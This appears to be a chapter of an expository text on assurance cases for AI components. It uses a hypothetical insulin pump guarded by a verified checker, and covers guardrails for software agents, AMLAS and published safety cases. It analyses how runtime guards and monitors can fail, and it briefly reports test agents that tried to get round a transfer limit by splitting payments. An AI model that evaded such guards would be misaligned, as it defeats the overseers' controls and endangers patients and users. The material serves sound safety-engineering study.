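Under goal G7, the network makes a violating request on fewer than 3 in 10,000 patient-days. If the guard fails on 1 in 10,000 of the days with such a request, a violation takes effect on fewer than 3 in 100 million patient-days. With 50,000 users, that is at most about one violation every 22 months.

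Both figures have to use the same unit. G7 counts days, and a violating day could contain as many as 288 violating requests. If the guard failed independently on 1 in 10,000 violating requests, it would fail at least once on about 2.8% of days with 288 of them, which is more than 280 times as often as the calculation assumes. If each figure is a 95% confidence bound, the manufacturer can be only 90% confident that both hold, unless it knows more about how the two errors are related.

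The manufacturer can estimate the guard's probability of failure from tests. By the rule of three, a bound of 1 in 10,000 requires 30,000 violating days without a guard failure. Waiting for the network to produce them at the rate in G7 would take at least 100 million patient-days. Feeding violating requests straight to the guard is much quicker, but the formula requires the probability of failure in the situations where the network actually makes such requests, and artificial requests may not reproduce them.

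Suppose the network and the guard receive glucose readings over the same link, and it sometimes keeps repeating an old reading of 140 after the sensor has measured 62. The network then requests insulin, which L3 forbids at 62, and the guard allows the request because it also receives 140. If faults like this make the guard fail on one in ten violating days, violations take effect on up to 3 in 100,000 patient-days, a thousand times the earlier figure. Among 50,000 users, that is up to 1.5 a day instead of one every 22 months.

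Every proof about the guard's rules would still be valid, because the guard responds correctly to the reading it receives. Artificial requests sent over a working link would never reveal the problem. The manufacturer could number the readings so that the guard rejects a repeated one, or give the guard its own sensor. The separate sensors in process plants serve the same purpose.

For L1, the manufacturer doesn't need the multiplication, because the cap on the rate doesn't depend on glucose readings. If engineers prove that the guard enforces the cap and that no request can bypass the guard, L1 holds even if the network requests forty units every five minutes. Engineers don't need to test the network to support this claim, and it still holds after retraining. The remaining doubts concern the chip, the motor and the assumptions of the proof, which engineers can examine with conventional methods.

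A guard can also support strong claims when engineers are nearly certain that it has no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby call such guards "possibly perfect". Suppose the pump's guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing any fault and, in the worst case, a faulty guard never stops a violation. If the chance of a fault is unrelated to the network's violation rate, the expected rate of violations that take effect is below 3 in 10 million patient-days.

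That average combines two different outcomes, because all 50,000 pumps run the same guard. There is a 99.9% chance that no design fault in the guard lets a violation through on any pump. There is a 0.1% chance that the guard fails on all of them, in which case up to 15 users a day could have a violation that takes effect. A regulator might reasonably treat this shared risk differently from one in which each pump fails independently.

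### How much credit to give the network

The formula also quantifies Bloomfield and Rushby's spectrum between dependability and trustworthiness. A safety case takes no "credit" for the AI component's own good behaviour at the dependability end and full credit at the trustworthiness end.

If the manufacturer takes no credit for the pump's network, it has to assume that the network makes a violating request every day. A guard that fails on 1 in 10,000 such days then allows about five violations a day among 50,000 users. To reach 3 violations in 100 million patient-days under that assumption, the guard would have to be more than 3,000 times as reliable.

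If the manufacturer takes credit for the figure in G7, it gets that factor of 3,000 from its tests, but G1 then depends on G7 again, along with the operational profile, the simulator and the tested version of the network. A case that takes no credit depends on none of these. It also covers a network that someone has tampered with, as long as the tampering can't reach the guard.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers took a similar approach when they began to use commercial software, or software of unknown origin, in critical systems. They couldn't inspect how it was made, so they relied on the architecture around it.

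Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue for "safe use of AI" over "safe AI", which means making the AI itself safe. Developers tend to rely more on the latter as AI takes over more of a system, and Bloomfield and Rushby think this is the wrong direction. They consider it intractable to "align" opaque systems with human intentions, and they want regulators to require external monitoring, partitioning and fail-safe mechanisms in high-risk applications.

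Their argument is strong for a component like the pump's network, because three inequalities express its limits. It is weaker for a language model that answers letters or does research, and they acknowledge the difficulty. People often can't specify what a correct answer is in such work, so the checker will probably need AI too. Some solutions, though, are easy to check even when they are hard to find. For example, a conventional program can confirm that a delivery schedule keeps every driver within their permitted working hours, whatever produced it.

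### Guards that depend on perception

To check an action, a guard needs a model of how the world works and an estimate of the world's current state. Engineers can write down and verify the model for many machines. Braking distances, for example, follow from physics. Estimating the state can be much harder. A drone's guard can read its position from a conventional navigation system and turn the drone back at the edge of its permitted airspace, but a self-driving car's guard usually needs learned software to find the pedestrians in a camera image.

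Bloomfield and Rushby call the drone "assuredly guarded" and the car "unassuredly guarded". They point out that designers can sometimes move a system from one group to the other by changing its job. For example, a driverless shuttle bus on its own fenced track doesn't need to recognise traffic.

Another approach is to give the guard a simpler sensor and a narrower task. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of automatic emergency braking. With a radar and a model of how the car moves, strong assurance is feasible for forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. That leaves out most of the 37 categories into which a US government study sorted 5.9 million accidents. In tests by the American Automobile Association, existing emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and had no effect on sideways collisions at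 junctions.

A guard with learned perception could recognise more dangers, and sooner, but it can also be wrong about what is there. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona hit a pedestrian who was walking with a bicycle. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and never determined her path. Even a perfect rule for when to brake would have relied on this faulty information. Bloomfield and Rushby say that developers now have better methods of combining sensor data, but that nobody knows how to provide assurance for these methods.

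Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse perception systems are generally more reliable than single ones. If two differently trained systems each failed on 1 in 10,000 occasions and the failures were independent, both would fail together on 1 in 100 million. But they see no feasible way to validate independence, because showing it by test would require as many trials as showing the final failure rate. They also see no strong reason to expect it, since some scenes are hard to interpret and may cause every system to fail at once.

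A 2024 paper proposes using learned perception only to reduce how often an emergency brake has to act. The brake uses a simple sensor and provides the safety, while the learned layer sits between it and the main driving system and acts earlier. Suppose the main system takes an object on the road for a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The emergency brake would engage hard at the last moment, but the learned layer detects an unidentified obstruction sooner and has the car change lanes. Because the safety case relies on the learned layer only to make emergency braking less frequent, a failure rate estimated from samples may be enough.

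A variant has several emergency systems, each for particular conditions, and a learned selector that turns off those that don't apply. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the selector is simple enough for ordinary testing and training to provide adequate assurance. Safety then depends directly on the selector, which could turn off the brake the car needs if it misclassifies a city street as a highway. The claim about the whole system would again rest on a sample of situations.

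The pump's guard would need learned perception only if the manufacturer added a limit such as "no insulin during hard exercise" and used a movement sensor to recognise exercise.

### Guards that intervene too often

A guard that set every rate to zero would satisfy L1 to L3 but make the pump useless. Less extreme guards can also do harm. Suppose a patient sleeps on the sensor, and the pressure causes false readings below 70 for two hours. The guard follows L3 and withholds insulin the patient needs. A patient woken every night by false alarms may also start to ignore the real ones.

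Emergency braking has the same problem. It may trigger when the main system is already steering round an obstacle, or brake hard when a small reduction in speed would be enough. The car behind may then hit the braking car. The main system may also have to reject a safe, efficient manoeuvre to avoid triggering the brake. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers have to design all the layers together, while keeping them different enough that they don't share faults.

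For the pump, this means training and testing the network with the guard on as well as off. The network's only input is glucose readings, so if it is trained without the guard, it cannot learn that high glucose may follow from a dose the guard reduced.

The guard's interventions are also useful evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend monitoring the lesser claims in a safety case with run-time checks, which they describe as safety performance indicators. If G7 is true, the guards of 50,000 pumps should have to override the network on fewer than about 15 patient-days each day. If the rate were 40 a day for a month, the manufacturer would learn that real days differ from the simulated ones, probably long before any patient came to harm. This works only if the pumps record and report overrides.

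### Guards for software agents

Limits on a software agent are harder to express than a limit on the rate of insulin. Whether an agent may delete a file can depend on who owns the file, what the agent did earlier and whether someone has confirmed the request. In 2026, researchers proposed several kinds of guard for software agents. The guards differ in how much of the safety claim is proved and how much still rests on samples.

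#### Checking each action against fixed rules

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes the design closest to the pump's guard. The agent must describe each action in a strict format. A fixed program translates the description into a logical formula and adds the current state of the system and the safety rules. A solver then searches for values that make the combined formula true. If it finds a contradiction, meaning that no such values exist, the guardrail blocks the action.

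Wu and colleagues prove by induction that the system never leaves the set of states the rules allow. The system starts in an allowed state, and each step either blocks the action and changes nothing or leads to another allowed state. The proof holds for any model and does not require sampling the agent's behaviour. But it assumes that every action passes through the checker, that nobody can alter the rules, and that the formula describes everything the action does. A transfer with an effect missing from the formula could break a rule without causing a contradiction.

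A request that does not contradict the rules can still be unsafe. When a formula leaves a value open, the solver can choose one that fits the rules. If the pump's glucose reading were missing, a request for two units per hour would pass because the solver could set the reading to 120. A stricter check searches for any possible value that would break a rule. It would block this request because a reading of 60 would break one. The two checks give the same result only if the formula fixes every value that matters. Wu and colleagues fix the values that the agent supplies, so their proof is most reliable when the system also has exact values for the rest of the state.

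The experiments used a financial task in which models tried to get round a transfer limit by splitting a large payment into small ones. Such a limit, like L2, works only if the guard remembers earlier actions. No attack succeeded, the guard blocked no legitimate transfer, and the core calculation averaged 0.44 milliseconds. The paper describes the experiments as illustrations of the mechanism and claims no statistical result.

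#### Learning the consequences from logs

Fixed rules are not enough when the same action can have several outcomes. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) describes a filter built from logs of past operation. Engineers describe the agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as "has permission to write" or "has received confirmation". They then use the logs to estimate how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another.

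The method allows for error in those estimates. For each combination of situation and action, it calculates a margin:

β = √((2/n) × ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ))

Here, n is the number of records used, k is the number of possible outcomes (at least two), R is the number of combinations, and δ is the accepted chance that at least one margin is too small. The true probabilities may differ from the estimates by a total of β, so the total probability of harmful outcomes may be up to β/2 higher than estimated. With 1,000 records, two outcomes, 200 combinations and a δ of 5%, β is about 0.13. A harmful outcome that never appeared in those records could still have a probability of 6.7%.

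The method then works backwards from the end of the task. At each step, it assumes that the agent takes the worst permitted action and that the probabilities are the worst the margins allow. This gives an upper limit on the chance of harm during the task. The method forbids actions until the limit is low enough. Baheri and Wei prove that, with confidence 1 − δ, the limit holds for every agent that obeys the filter. A developer can replace the language model without redoing the calculations as long as the environment and the tools stay the same.

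This proof starts from a sample of the environment's responses, not of the agent's good behaviour. That is an advantage when the environment is stable. A file system, for example, responds to a deletion in the same way whichever model orders it. In one test, the logs came from a competent agent and contained no harmful sequence. A simpler filter, which treated any danger absent from the logs as impossible, certified zero risk, but an adversary caused harm every time. The filter with margins forbade only 4.2% of the combinations, and the adversary never succeeded against it.

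With the filter, seven controllers, six of them language models, also had no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes. Without it, the worst controller was unsafe in 84.7% of its episodes. This result adds little to the proof, because only 39 of each controller's 150 episodes contained an attack, and every attack used the same kind of instruction. The filter raised one small model's success rate from 3.3% to 38.7%, because blocking a premature step made the model go back and ask for confirmation. On a different benchmark, a grid with a dangerous area in the middle, the filter forbade about half of all combinations. It would have forbidden a quarter if the proof had not required leaving out some of the data.

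The analysis depends on the chosen facts, which must include everything about the past that affects what happens next. The engineers also have to list every possible outcome of each action. Baheri and Wei tested the first condition by checking whether knowing the previous situation, as well as the current one, helped to predict the next. When they deliberately removed the fact about confirmation, the test detected the omission. It found no problem with the full set of facts, but they say that such a test can only show that a choice of facts is inadequate, and can never certify that it is adequate.

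Under the paper's formula, if the outcome probabilities can vary with history by a total of η, the limit on harm rises by up to η/2 for each step. The largest difference in the file-system test was 0.08, small enough to be due to chance. But a real difference of that size would raise the limit by as much as 40 percentage points over a ten-step task. The logs are therefore too small to rule out an effect large enough to make the certificate useless.

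#### Acting only when every plausible situation is safe

An agent may also be wrong about its situation. For example, it may still believe that a folder holds temporary files after someone has started using it for shared results. In *SafeCommit* (2026), Akewar and Ranjan propose a guard that lists the plausible situations and permits an action only if it is safe in all of them. Otherwise, the guard runs a harmless check, such as looking up who owns the folder, or leaves the decision to someone else.

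The guard uses a calibrated threshold to determine which situations are plausible. Developers collect past cases in which they know the truth and score how badly the true situation fitted the evidence. With 2,000 cases and a 5% target, they set the threshold at the 1,901st lowest score, and the guard keeps every situation that scores no higher. If future cases resemble the past ones, the guard will keep the true situation at least 95% of the time. Akewar and Ranjan prove that the chance of an unsafe action is then at most 5%, provided the guard's table of which actions are safe in each situation is correct.

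If the true situation is on the list, it follows logically that the action is safe. Whether it is on the list depends on the sample of past cases and on whether the guard considered that situation at all. Calibration can't add a situation the guard failed to consider. In the simulator, unsafe actions rose from 2.6% to 10.1% when the guard failed to consider the true situation in about 10% of cases.

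In the simulator, caution also kept the guard from completing many tasks when it could not make enquiries. It acted unsafely in 2.5% of episodes, declined to act in 52.8% and completed only 44.7% of tasks. When it could make up to two enquiries, it completed 97.4%, with almost the same rate of unsafe actions. Enquiries in the simulator always gave correct answers, but real ones may not.

A 5% limit applies to one decision. If an agent made 20 independent decisions, each with a 5% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe action would be 64%. Akewar and Ranjan acknowledge that a long task needs a total risk budget or fresh certification after each change. This kind of guarantee would be far too weak for a device like the pump, which acts 288 times a day.

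#### Combining the guarantees of several layers

A guard can check an agent's plan against policy, but it can't determine from the plan whether a corridor will be empty when a robot arrives. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) therefore argue for three layers. One checks the plan before any observation of the world, another checks that current conditions are within those the designers approved, and the third controls movement as it happens. Each layer has a contract that states its assumptions and the probability that it will deliver its guarantee if they hold.

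If the layers keep their guarantees with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the system is safe with a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2. If each layer's probability is 99%, the system's is at least 97%. This bound follows from probability theory and doesn't require the layers to fail independently. The exact probability that all three work is the probability that the first works, times the probability that the second works given that the first does, times the probability that the third works given that both others do.

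Bensalem and colleagues say that developers have to estimate those probabilities from records of operation, and estimate them again when the language model changes. None of them comes from a proof about the agent. Ordinary confidence bounds don't apply directly, because each step of an agent's run depends on the steps before it. They leave the estimation as an open problem, so for now the architecture provides a formula without values for its probabilities.

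This system counts as unsafe if any layer fails, so shared faults, which make layers fail together, reduce its overall risk. If three layers at 99% always fail on the same occasions, the system is safe 99% of the time, and a developer who assumed independence would be too pessimistic in calculating about 97%. The same assumption would be too optimistic for the pump, which breaks a limit only if the network makes a violating request and the guard fails to stop it, because any tendency to fail together raises that risk.

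## What development records and published cases contribute

The argument for the pump's guard would be the same whether the manufacturer trained the network carefully or bought it from an unknown supplier. Many safety engineers think a record of how developers specified, trained and checked a learned component can justify giving it some credit, in addition to any guard around it.

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, argue that established software methods don't fit machine learning, because developers replace the detailed specification with examples for the model to learn from. Engineers therefore have to collect evidence at each step of development and connect it in an explicit argument. The aim is to justify confidence that the component is safe in one system and one setting, rather than that it performs well in general,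 since the same detector could be safe in a slow shuttle and dangerous in a fast car.

Aviation authorities cannot inspect a pilot's brain, so they already rely on training, examinations and supervised flying. *Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities* (2026), a preprint, examines the assurance principles for humans, software and machine learning side by side. The analogy with people is weak in one respect, because examiners know from long experience how pilots who pass tend to behave in situations the examination did not cover, and nobody has comparable experience with neural networks.

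### The six stages of AMLAS

The York group published the first version of its method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). The method's six stages run alongside development. For each stage, the team fills in a GSN pattern with its own documents, and the completed patterns together form a safety case for the component.

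| Stage | Main claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component satisfies its share of the system's safety requirements in the defined environment | The arguments from the later stages |
| 2. Requirements | The requirements written for the model preserve the intent of the system's requirements | Expert review or simulation |
| 3. Data | The data are good enough to develop and verify the model | Checks of relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance |
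| 4. Learning | The developers built the model in a suitable way | Development log and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets each requirement on inputs that played no part in its development | Independent tests, with proofs where possible |
| 6. Deployment | The installed component still meets its requirements | Hardware checks, integration tests and plans for monitoring |

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a self-driving car that must recognise stop signs. In stage 1, the safety engineers decide how many signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparing it with a careful human driver, and convert this into requirements for the detector. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of camera frames where one is within 80 metres. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames, and the detector must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its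 true position.

These figures mean little unless we know how the rest of the car uses the detector's output. At 30 frames a second, the 1% requirement allows a false stop sign about every three seconds, so the software that decides when to brake has to wait until several frames show a sign. For the 95% requirement, if testers pool the frames from all signs, a detector that never sees one sign in twenty can score the same as one that misses an occasional frame of every sign, but only the first would let the car drive through a junction without stopping. Testers therefore have to choose between counting frames and counting signs, and the pump's manufacturer faces the same kind of choice between requests and days.

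In stage 2, the team translates the requirements into measurements that suit the model. For the stop signs it uses mean average precision, a single score that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors, and sets a minimum of 0.90. The developers then have to show that a model scoring above 0.90 satisfies all three original requirements, because good performance on one part of the score can hide poor performance on another. The team also lists the conditions under which the score must hold. The example has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, sign obstruction and sign damage.

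That makes 1,728 combinations. The data requirements of stage 3 include samples of every combination that can occur. If all can occur, then to bound the error rate at 1% in each with 95% confidence, the team needs about 300 images per combination, all processed without an error, or more than half a million images in total. Each further condition with three levels triples the number.

Stage 3 covers how the data is prepared as well as how much there is. In the example, the team uses German images for a car that will drive in Britain, so it has to remove signs that British roads don't have. It also trains the people who label the images, merges rare wildlife signs into one class, and adds synthetic images because it has too few showing heavy rain. Because a log records these choices and not only the number of images, a reviewer can ask, for instance, whether synthetic rain affects the detector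 the way real rain does.

The developers keep three sets of data apart: one for training, one for comparing candidate models and one for the final verification. Suppose the pump's manufacturer trains 20 networks, each of which would break the limits on 3 in 10,000 patient-days, and tests each on its own 10,000 simulated days. Each network has a 5% chance of showing no violations, so there is a 64% chance that at least one shows none. If the manufacturer picks that network and cites the same run in its assurance case, the claim of 95% confidence is false. The manufacturer needs to test the chosen network on fresh data. If the network fails that test and the developers use the failures to retrain it, they need fresh data again.

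### Tests and proofs at the verification stage

AMLAS verification data serve a different purpose from the random sample under the pump's goal G7. Paterson and colleagues want the people who gather the data to think like adversaries, and expect difficult but realistic cases to be over-represented, so a raw failure rate from such data doesn't estimate the failure rate in use.

Testers can still calculate a bound if they know how over-represented each kind of case is. Suppose that half of the 10,000 simulated days contain sensor dropouts, against 2% of days in real use. If the network passes every day, the bound on its overall violation rate is about 5.9 in 10,000, which is twice the figure for a random sample but far below the 2 in 100 that remained when the simulator left out dropouts. If the network instead fails on 50 of the dropout days, the raw rate is 50 in 10,000, but the estimate for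 real use is only 2 in 10,000.

Stage 5 also allows mathematical proofs about the model. In the stop-sign example, the engineers use a tool called DeepCert to add simulated fog to each verification image and prove that no amount below a certain level changes the classification. These proofs apply only to the images in the verification set. The pump's manufacturer could prove something similar about readings close to those it tested. If it allowed each of the twelve readings in all 2.88 million tested inputs to vary by five points either way, the proofs would cover at most about two in a trillion of the possible inputs.

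Paterson and colleagues say that formal methods can't yet handle many of the networks that industry uses, but the pump's network may be small enough. Verification tools can check whole ranges of readings at once, so they might prove that the network never requests more than three units per hour for any twelve readings from 40 to 400. That proof would justify the word "never" for L1 in network version 2.1.

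Compliance with L2 is harder to prove, because the network receives one hour of glucose readings and has no record of what the pump delivered over the last four hours. The manufacturer could prove it from the network alone only if the network never requested more than two units per hour on average, which is stricter than L1 and might leave some patients with too little insulin. Any such proof would apply only until the network was next retrained, and it wouldn't cover a memory fault that altered the network's stored numbers.

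### After installation

Moving a model to its final hardware can change it. In the stop-sign example, the car's small computer needs a lighter software library, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. The team therefore repeats the verification tests on that computer. Stage 6 also includes a log of deployment assumptions, such as which sensor the system has and what inputs it will receive, and a plan for detecting when those assumptions stop being true.

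Paterson and colleagues distinguish monitoring while the component runs, which can trigger a switch to another mode, from a slower review of whether the original requirements were right. Their example of such a review involves an AI system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis and is now in clinical trials and clinical use. During deployment, the team found hazards that its original analysis had missed. In one, the system correctly reported cancer but marked too little of the tissue on its map. This error would not have failed any test against the original requirements. The team went back to the hazard analysis behind stage 1.

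For the pump, stage 6 would supply two of the goals that the statistical argument still lacked, but it would not change the bound. One goal is about whether the network keeps behaving as it did in the tests, and the other is about whether anyone would notice if it didn't.

### How much the record is worth

Aviation researchers have condensed what regulators expect of conventional airborne systems into three "Overarching Properties". Intent means that the engineers defined the right behaviour, correctness means that the system does what they defined, and innocuity means that anything in the system beyond that definition does no unacceptable harm. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies these properties to an AI-assisted system for lining an aircraft up with the runway. DAL A is the most demanding design assurance level, for functions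 whose failure could be catastrophic.

An AMLAS record provides substantial evidence of intent, because stages 1 and 2 trace each requirement back to a hazard. Its evidence of correctness is mainly tests on a sample. Its evidence of innocuity is the weakest of the three, and a claim of bounded authority depends largely on innocuity. An engineer can search ordinary code for a routine that no requirement calls for, but a trained network has no separate part that can be identified as surplus.

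In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) describe the gaps between the assurance of autonomous AI systems and the integrity that engineers expect of conventional safety-critical systems. They trace these gaps to the causes of uncertainty in the assurance arguments and propose extensions to conventional methods. They conclude that combining the extensions in a single framework may narrow the gaps somewhat.

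The development record could raise an assessor's prior confidence that the network has no faults. Raising it from 10% to 50% would nearly halve the conservative bound after 10,000 clean patient-days, but nobody has the data to determine how much confidence a well-kept record justifies. Conventional aircraft software has been in service for decades, so engineers can check whether careful development led to few failures. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that the public evidence for AMLAS so far concerns whether teams can apply it. They list as open questions how to choose precise safety metrics, how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds, and how to keep the evidence valid once the system is in use.

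### The component's place in the whole case

An AMLAS case stops at the edge of the component. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, show where it fits in a larger one. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, and the argument has four parts, each with its own patterns:

- An ethics argument weighs safety against other values, such as privacy, fairness and people's freedom to decide for themselves.
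- A system safety argument deals with hazards in the whole system and with controls such as redundancy, monitoring and human oversight.
- An argument about purpose-specific models covers components trained for one task, and uses AMLAS.
- An argument about general-purpose models covers components that somebody built without a particular system in mind.

In the pump's case, limits L1 to L3 and the guard belong to the system safety argument, while the network's training record belongs to the argument about purpose-specific models. The ethics argument is needed too, because a cap of three units per hour might suit most patients but undertreat those with strong insulin resistance, and engineers can't decide alone whether that trade-off is fair.

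The parts of an assurance case depend on one another. Habli and colleagues describe an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors identify a dangerous recommendation, such as giving a drug that raises blood pressure to a patient whose pressure is already high, and the developers then penalise that recommendation during training. The clinical and technical claims have to refer to the same behaviour. If the system could start an infusion by itself, another part of the case would still have to set a limit on the dose.

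### Published cases

#### SMIRK, an emergency brake in a simulator

Few companies publish complete safety cases for learned components, but researchers published an early one for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that uses machine learning to recognise pedestrians on rural roads. Borg and colleagues built SMIRK and described its safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). They released the software and the case under an open-source licence and produced all 34 of the documents and other items that AMLAS prescribes.

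The top claim of the SMIRK safety case follows the AMLAS pattern and states that the learned component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it in the defined environment. All the evidence comes from a commercial simulator, so the word "safe" in the paper's title applies only to a simulated car. The case deliberately leaves the argument from simulation to real roads undeveloped, and Borg and colleagues state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. No regulator had to approve the case. Paterson and colleagues welcome it as an independent trial of AMLAS, their method, and anyone can check it because everything is public. It shows that a small team can complete the whole argument.

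SMIRK's learned component recognises pedestrians, and its requirements concern how well it does so. Limits on how hard and how long the car may brake would belong to the surrounding system. An assurance case of this kind can be complete without bounding the component's authority, leaving that to a separate argument.

#### A dosing adviser

The AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure, is a closer match to the pump. It is the kind of sepsis system that Habli and colleagues describe, and Festor and colleagues applied AMLAS to it. According to Paterson and colleagues, the first two stages were the hardest, because sepsis is complex and doctors are often uncertain which treatment is right. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to define unsafe treatments together before anyone could write requirements for the model.

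The top claim in this case concerns recommendations, and a doctor decides whether to follow them. The system therefore has no formal authority over the patient's treatment, but its actual authority depends on how readily doctors accept its advice. Habli and colleagues point out that staff may not feel safe to disagree with an AI system, and that it often can't explain its reasons. If tired doctors accept nearly every dose it recommends, the system has close to full authority, and the case needs evidence about how the doctors behave as well as about the model.

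The AI Clinician was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards or penalties, but AMLAS was written mainly for models that learn from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the AMLAS stages to reinforcement learning and illustrates them with a vehicle that has to reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and spend as little time as possible in unsafe zones. The last requirement is a natural instruction for a learning program, but it sets no maximum time. A safety case would need a numerical limit and a way to enforce it.

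#### Valet parking and the limits of the operating domain

A case can also contain the right claims without any measure of how far to trust them. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, found this in a published safety case for a self-parking car. The top requirement was that the car must not hit a pedestrian unless the car is standing still, but the case did not quantify confidence in the object detector that triggers the emergency brake.

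They propose calculating that confidence while the car is driving. Their method combines uncertainty about the model and its data with current conditions such as rain, fog, light and speed. It requires a precise operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which a system is meant to operate. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance start with limits from a hazard analysis and use a program to refine them from simulated drives.

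One of the paper's example results shows the risk in that last step. At speeds above about 57 kilometres per hour in heavy rain, the learned rules place the car inside its domain when visibility is below 2.6 kilometres and outside it when visibility is better, assuming the rules measure fog by visibility, as the paper's list of limits does. An engineer would expect the reverse. The rule may reflect a chance pattern in the simulated drives. If such a rule controlled when a pump or a car relied on a component, the limit would rest on a finite sample.

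#### Aurora's driverless trucks

Aurora Innovation runs driverless freight trucks in Texas. The top claim of its safety case is that its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. The company's public framework divides this into claims that the vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. According to the trade press article *Third-party audit endorses Aurora’s autonomous trucking safety case*, the evidence includes engineering analyses, simulation, closed-course tests and data from real roads.

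Edge Case, a firm that specialises in the safety of autonomous systems, spent three months reviewing the case. It compared the overall structure and a representative sample of the evidence with guidance from the US road safety agency and with industry standards, including UL 4600, which covers safety cases for autonomous products. It concluded that the case was "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained."

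All three parts of that verdict concern the argument and its upkeep, so a case could meet them even if one of its failure rates were underestimated. The article also doesn't list the goals that Aurora still has to support, so outsiders can't tell how large the remaining gap is.

Reviewing a sample of the evidence has the same statistical limits as testing. Suppose a safety case cites 1,000 items and a reviewer checks 60 of them at random without finding a flaw. The reviewer can then be 95% confident only that no more than about 47 of the 1,000 are flawed. Whether those flaws matter depends on where they are, because a single flawed item can break a branch of the argument that has no other support. Reviewers would do better to check every item under the most important claims and sample the rest.

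Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Aurora says he took no part in choosing the project and did not review or influence the findings. That may well be true, but outsiders can conclude less from a favourable review because Edge Case's staff knew that their client's chief executive helps oversee their firm. Publishing the full review, including the evidence sampled and the objections raised, would let readers rely less on Edge Case's independence.

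### Components that somebody else trained

AMLAS assumes that safety case writers can see the training data and the development log. A company that builds a product around a large language model usually rents the model from another firm and sees neither. Paterson and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with traditional learned components, not large language models.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes two kinds of safety work that have developed separately. Model developers work upstream, asking, for example, whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, regardless of the product it is used in. Traditional safety engineers work downstream, asking what a system can do on a particular road, at a given speed and in given weather.

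Whether a model's authority over an insulin pump is bounded depends mostly on the pump, which contains the motor, the guard and the limits. Evidence from the model's development is still relevant. If the model is good at finding ways around restrictions, engineers have to search harder for routes past the guard. But a developer's report that the model refuses to help with weapons gives no information about how it will dose insulin.

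In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) consider closed-source general-purpose models in safety-critical systems, such as conversational clinical assistants and software that explains a self-driving car's decisions in real time. They argue that the development of these models can be too complex for assurance methods designed for a single context. They use the BIG argument to set out what the builder of such a system has to consider upstream and downstream.

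Applying the AMLAS stages to an invented addition to the pump shows the difficulty. Suppose the manufacturer rents a language model to read patients' messages, such as "about to eat a large pizza", and lets the model request an extra dose. The manufacturer can still carry out stages 1 and 2, because it knows what the pump has to do. However, it has no training data to examine in stage 3 and no development log in stage 4. In stage 5 it can test the model on messages it supplies, but if those come from the internet, it can't show that they are independent of the training data. The model may have trained on them, in which case a good score might reflect memory.

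Stage 6 is affected most. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a supplier may update its model outside the system owner's control, so the owner can no longer assume that the version it assured will stay in place. A conventional safety case is largely settled once engineers have validated the system, and it stays valid until the next design change, but here the supplier decides when the design changes. If the supplier updates the model every month, the count of clean days under a goal like G7 resets to zero each time, possibly without the manufacturer knowing.

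Lee and colleagues add that many AI systems do tasks that have no stable set of right answers. Evaluators then compare the system with the people or software it replaces, which nobody formally certified either. Requiring a new product to be no worse than what it replaces can be sensible, but this test doesn't limit how bad a single error can be, because two systems with the same average performance can differ greatly in their worst failures.

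The manufacturer can ask for a fixed version and for notice of changes, and a supplier may agree to let a reviewer see some of its records. Without that, the manufacturer can claim almost none of the credit in stages 3 and 4, and the pump depends on its guard. The argument for L1 based on the guard still holds if the extra dose passes through the same check.

### What standards and regulators accept

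Published standards so far allow learned components a role in safety but provide no fixed way to convert a good development record into a failure rate. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024, gives guidance on AI and functional safety in general but contains no requirements. It sorts AI technologies into three classes: those that existing safety standards can cover, those for which engineers can fill the gaps with other known methods, and those for which no known set of methods is enough.

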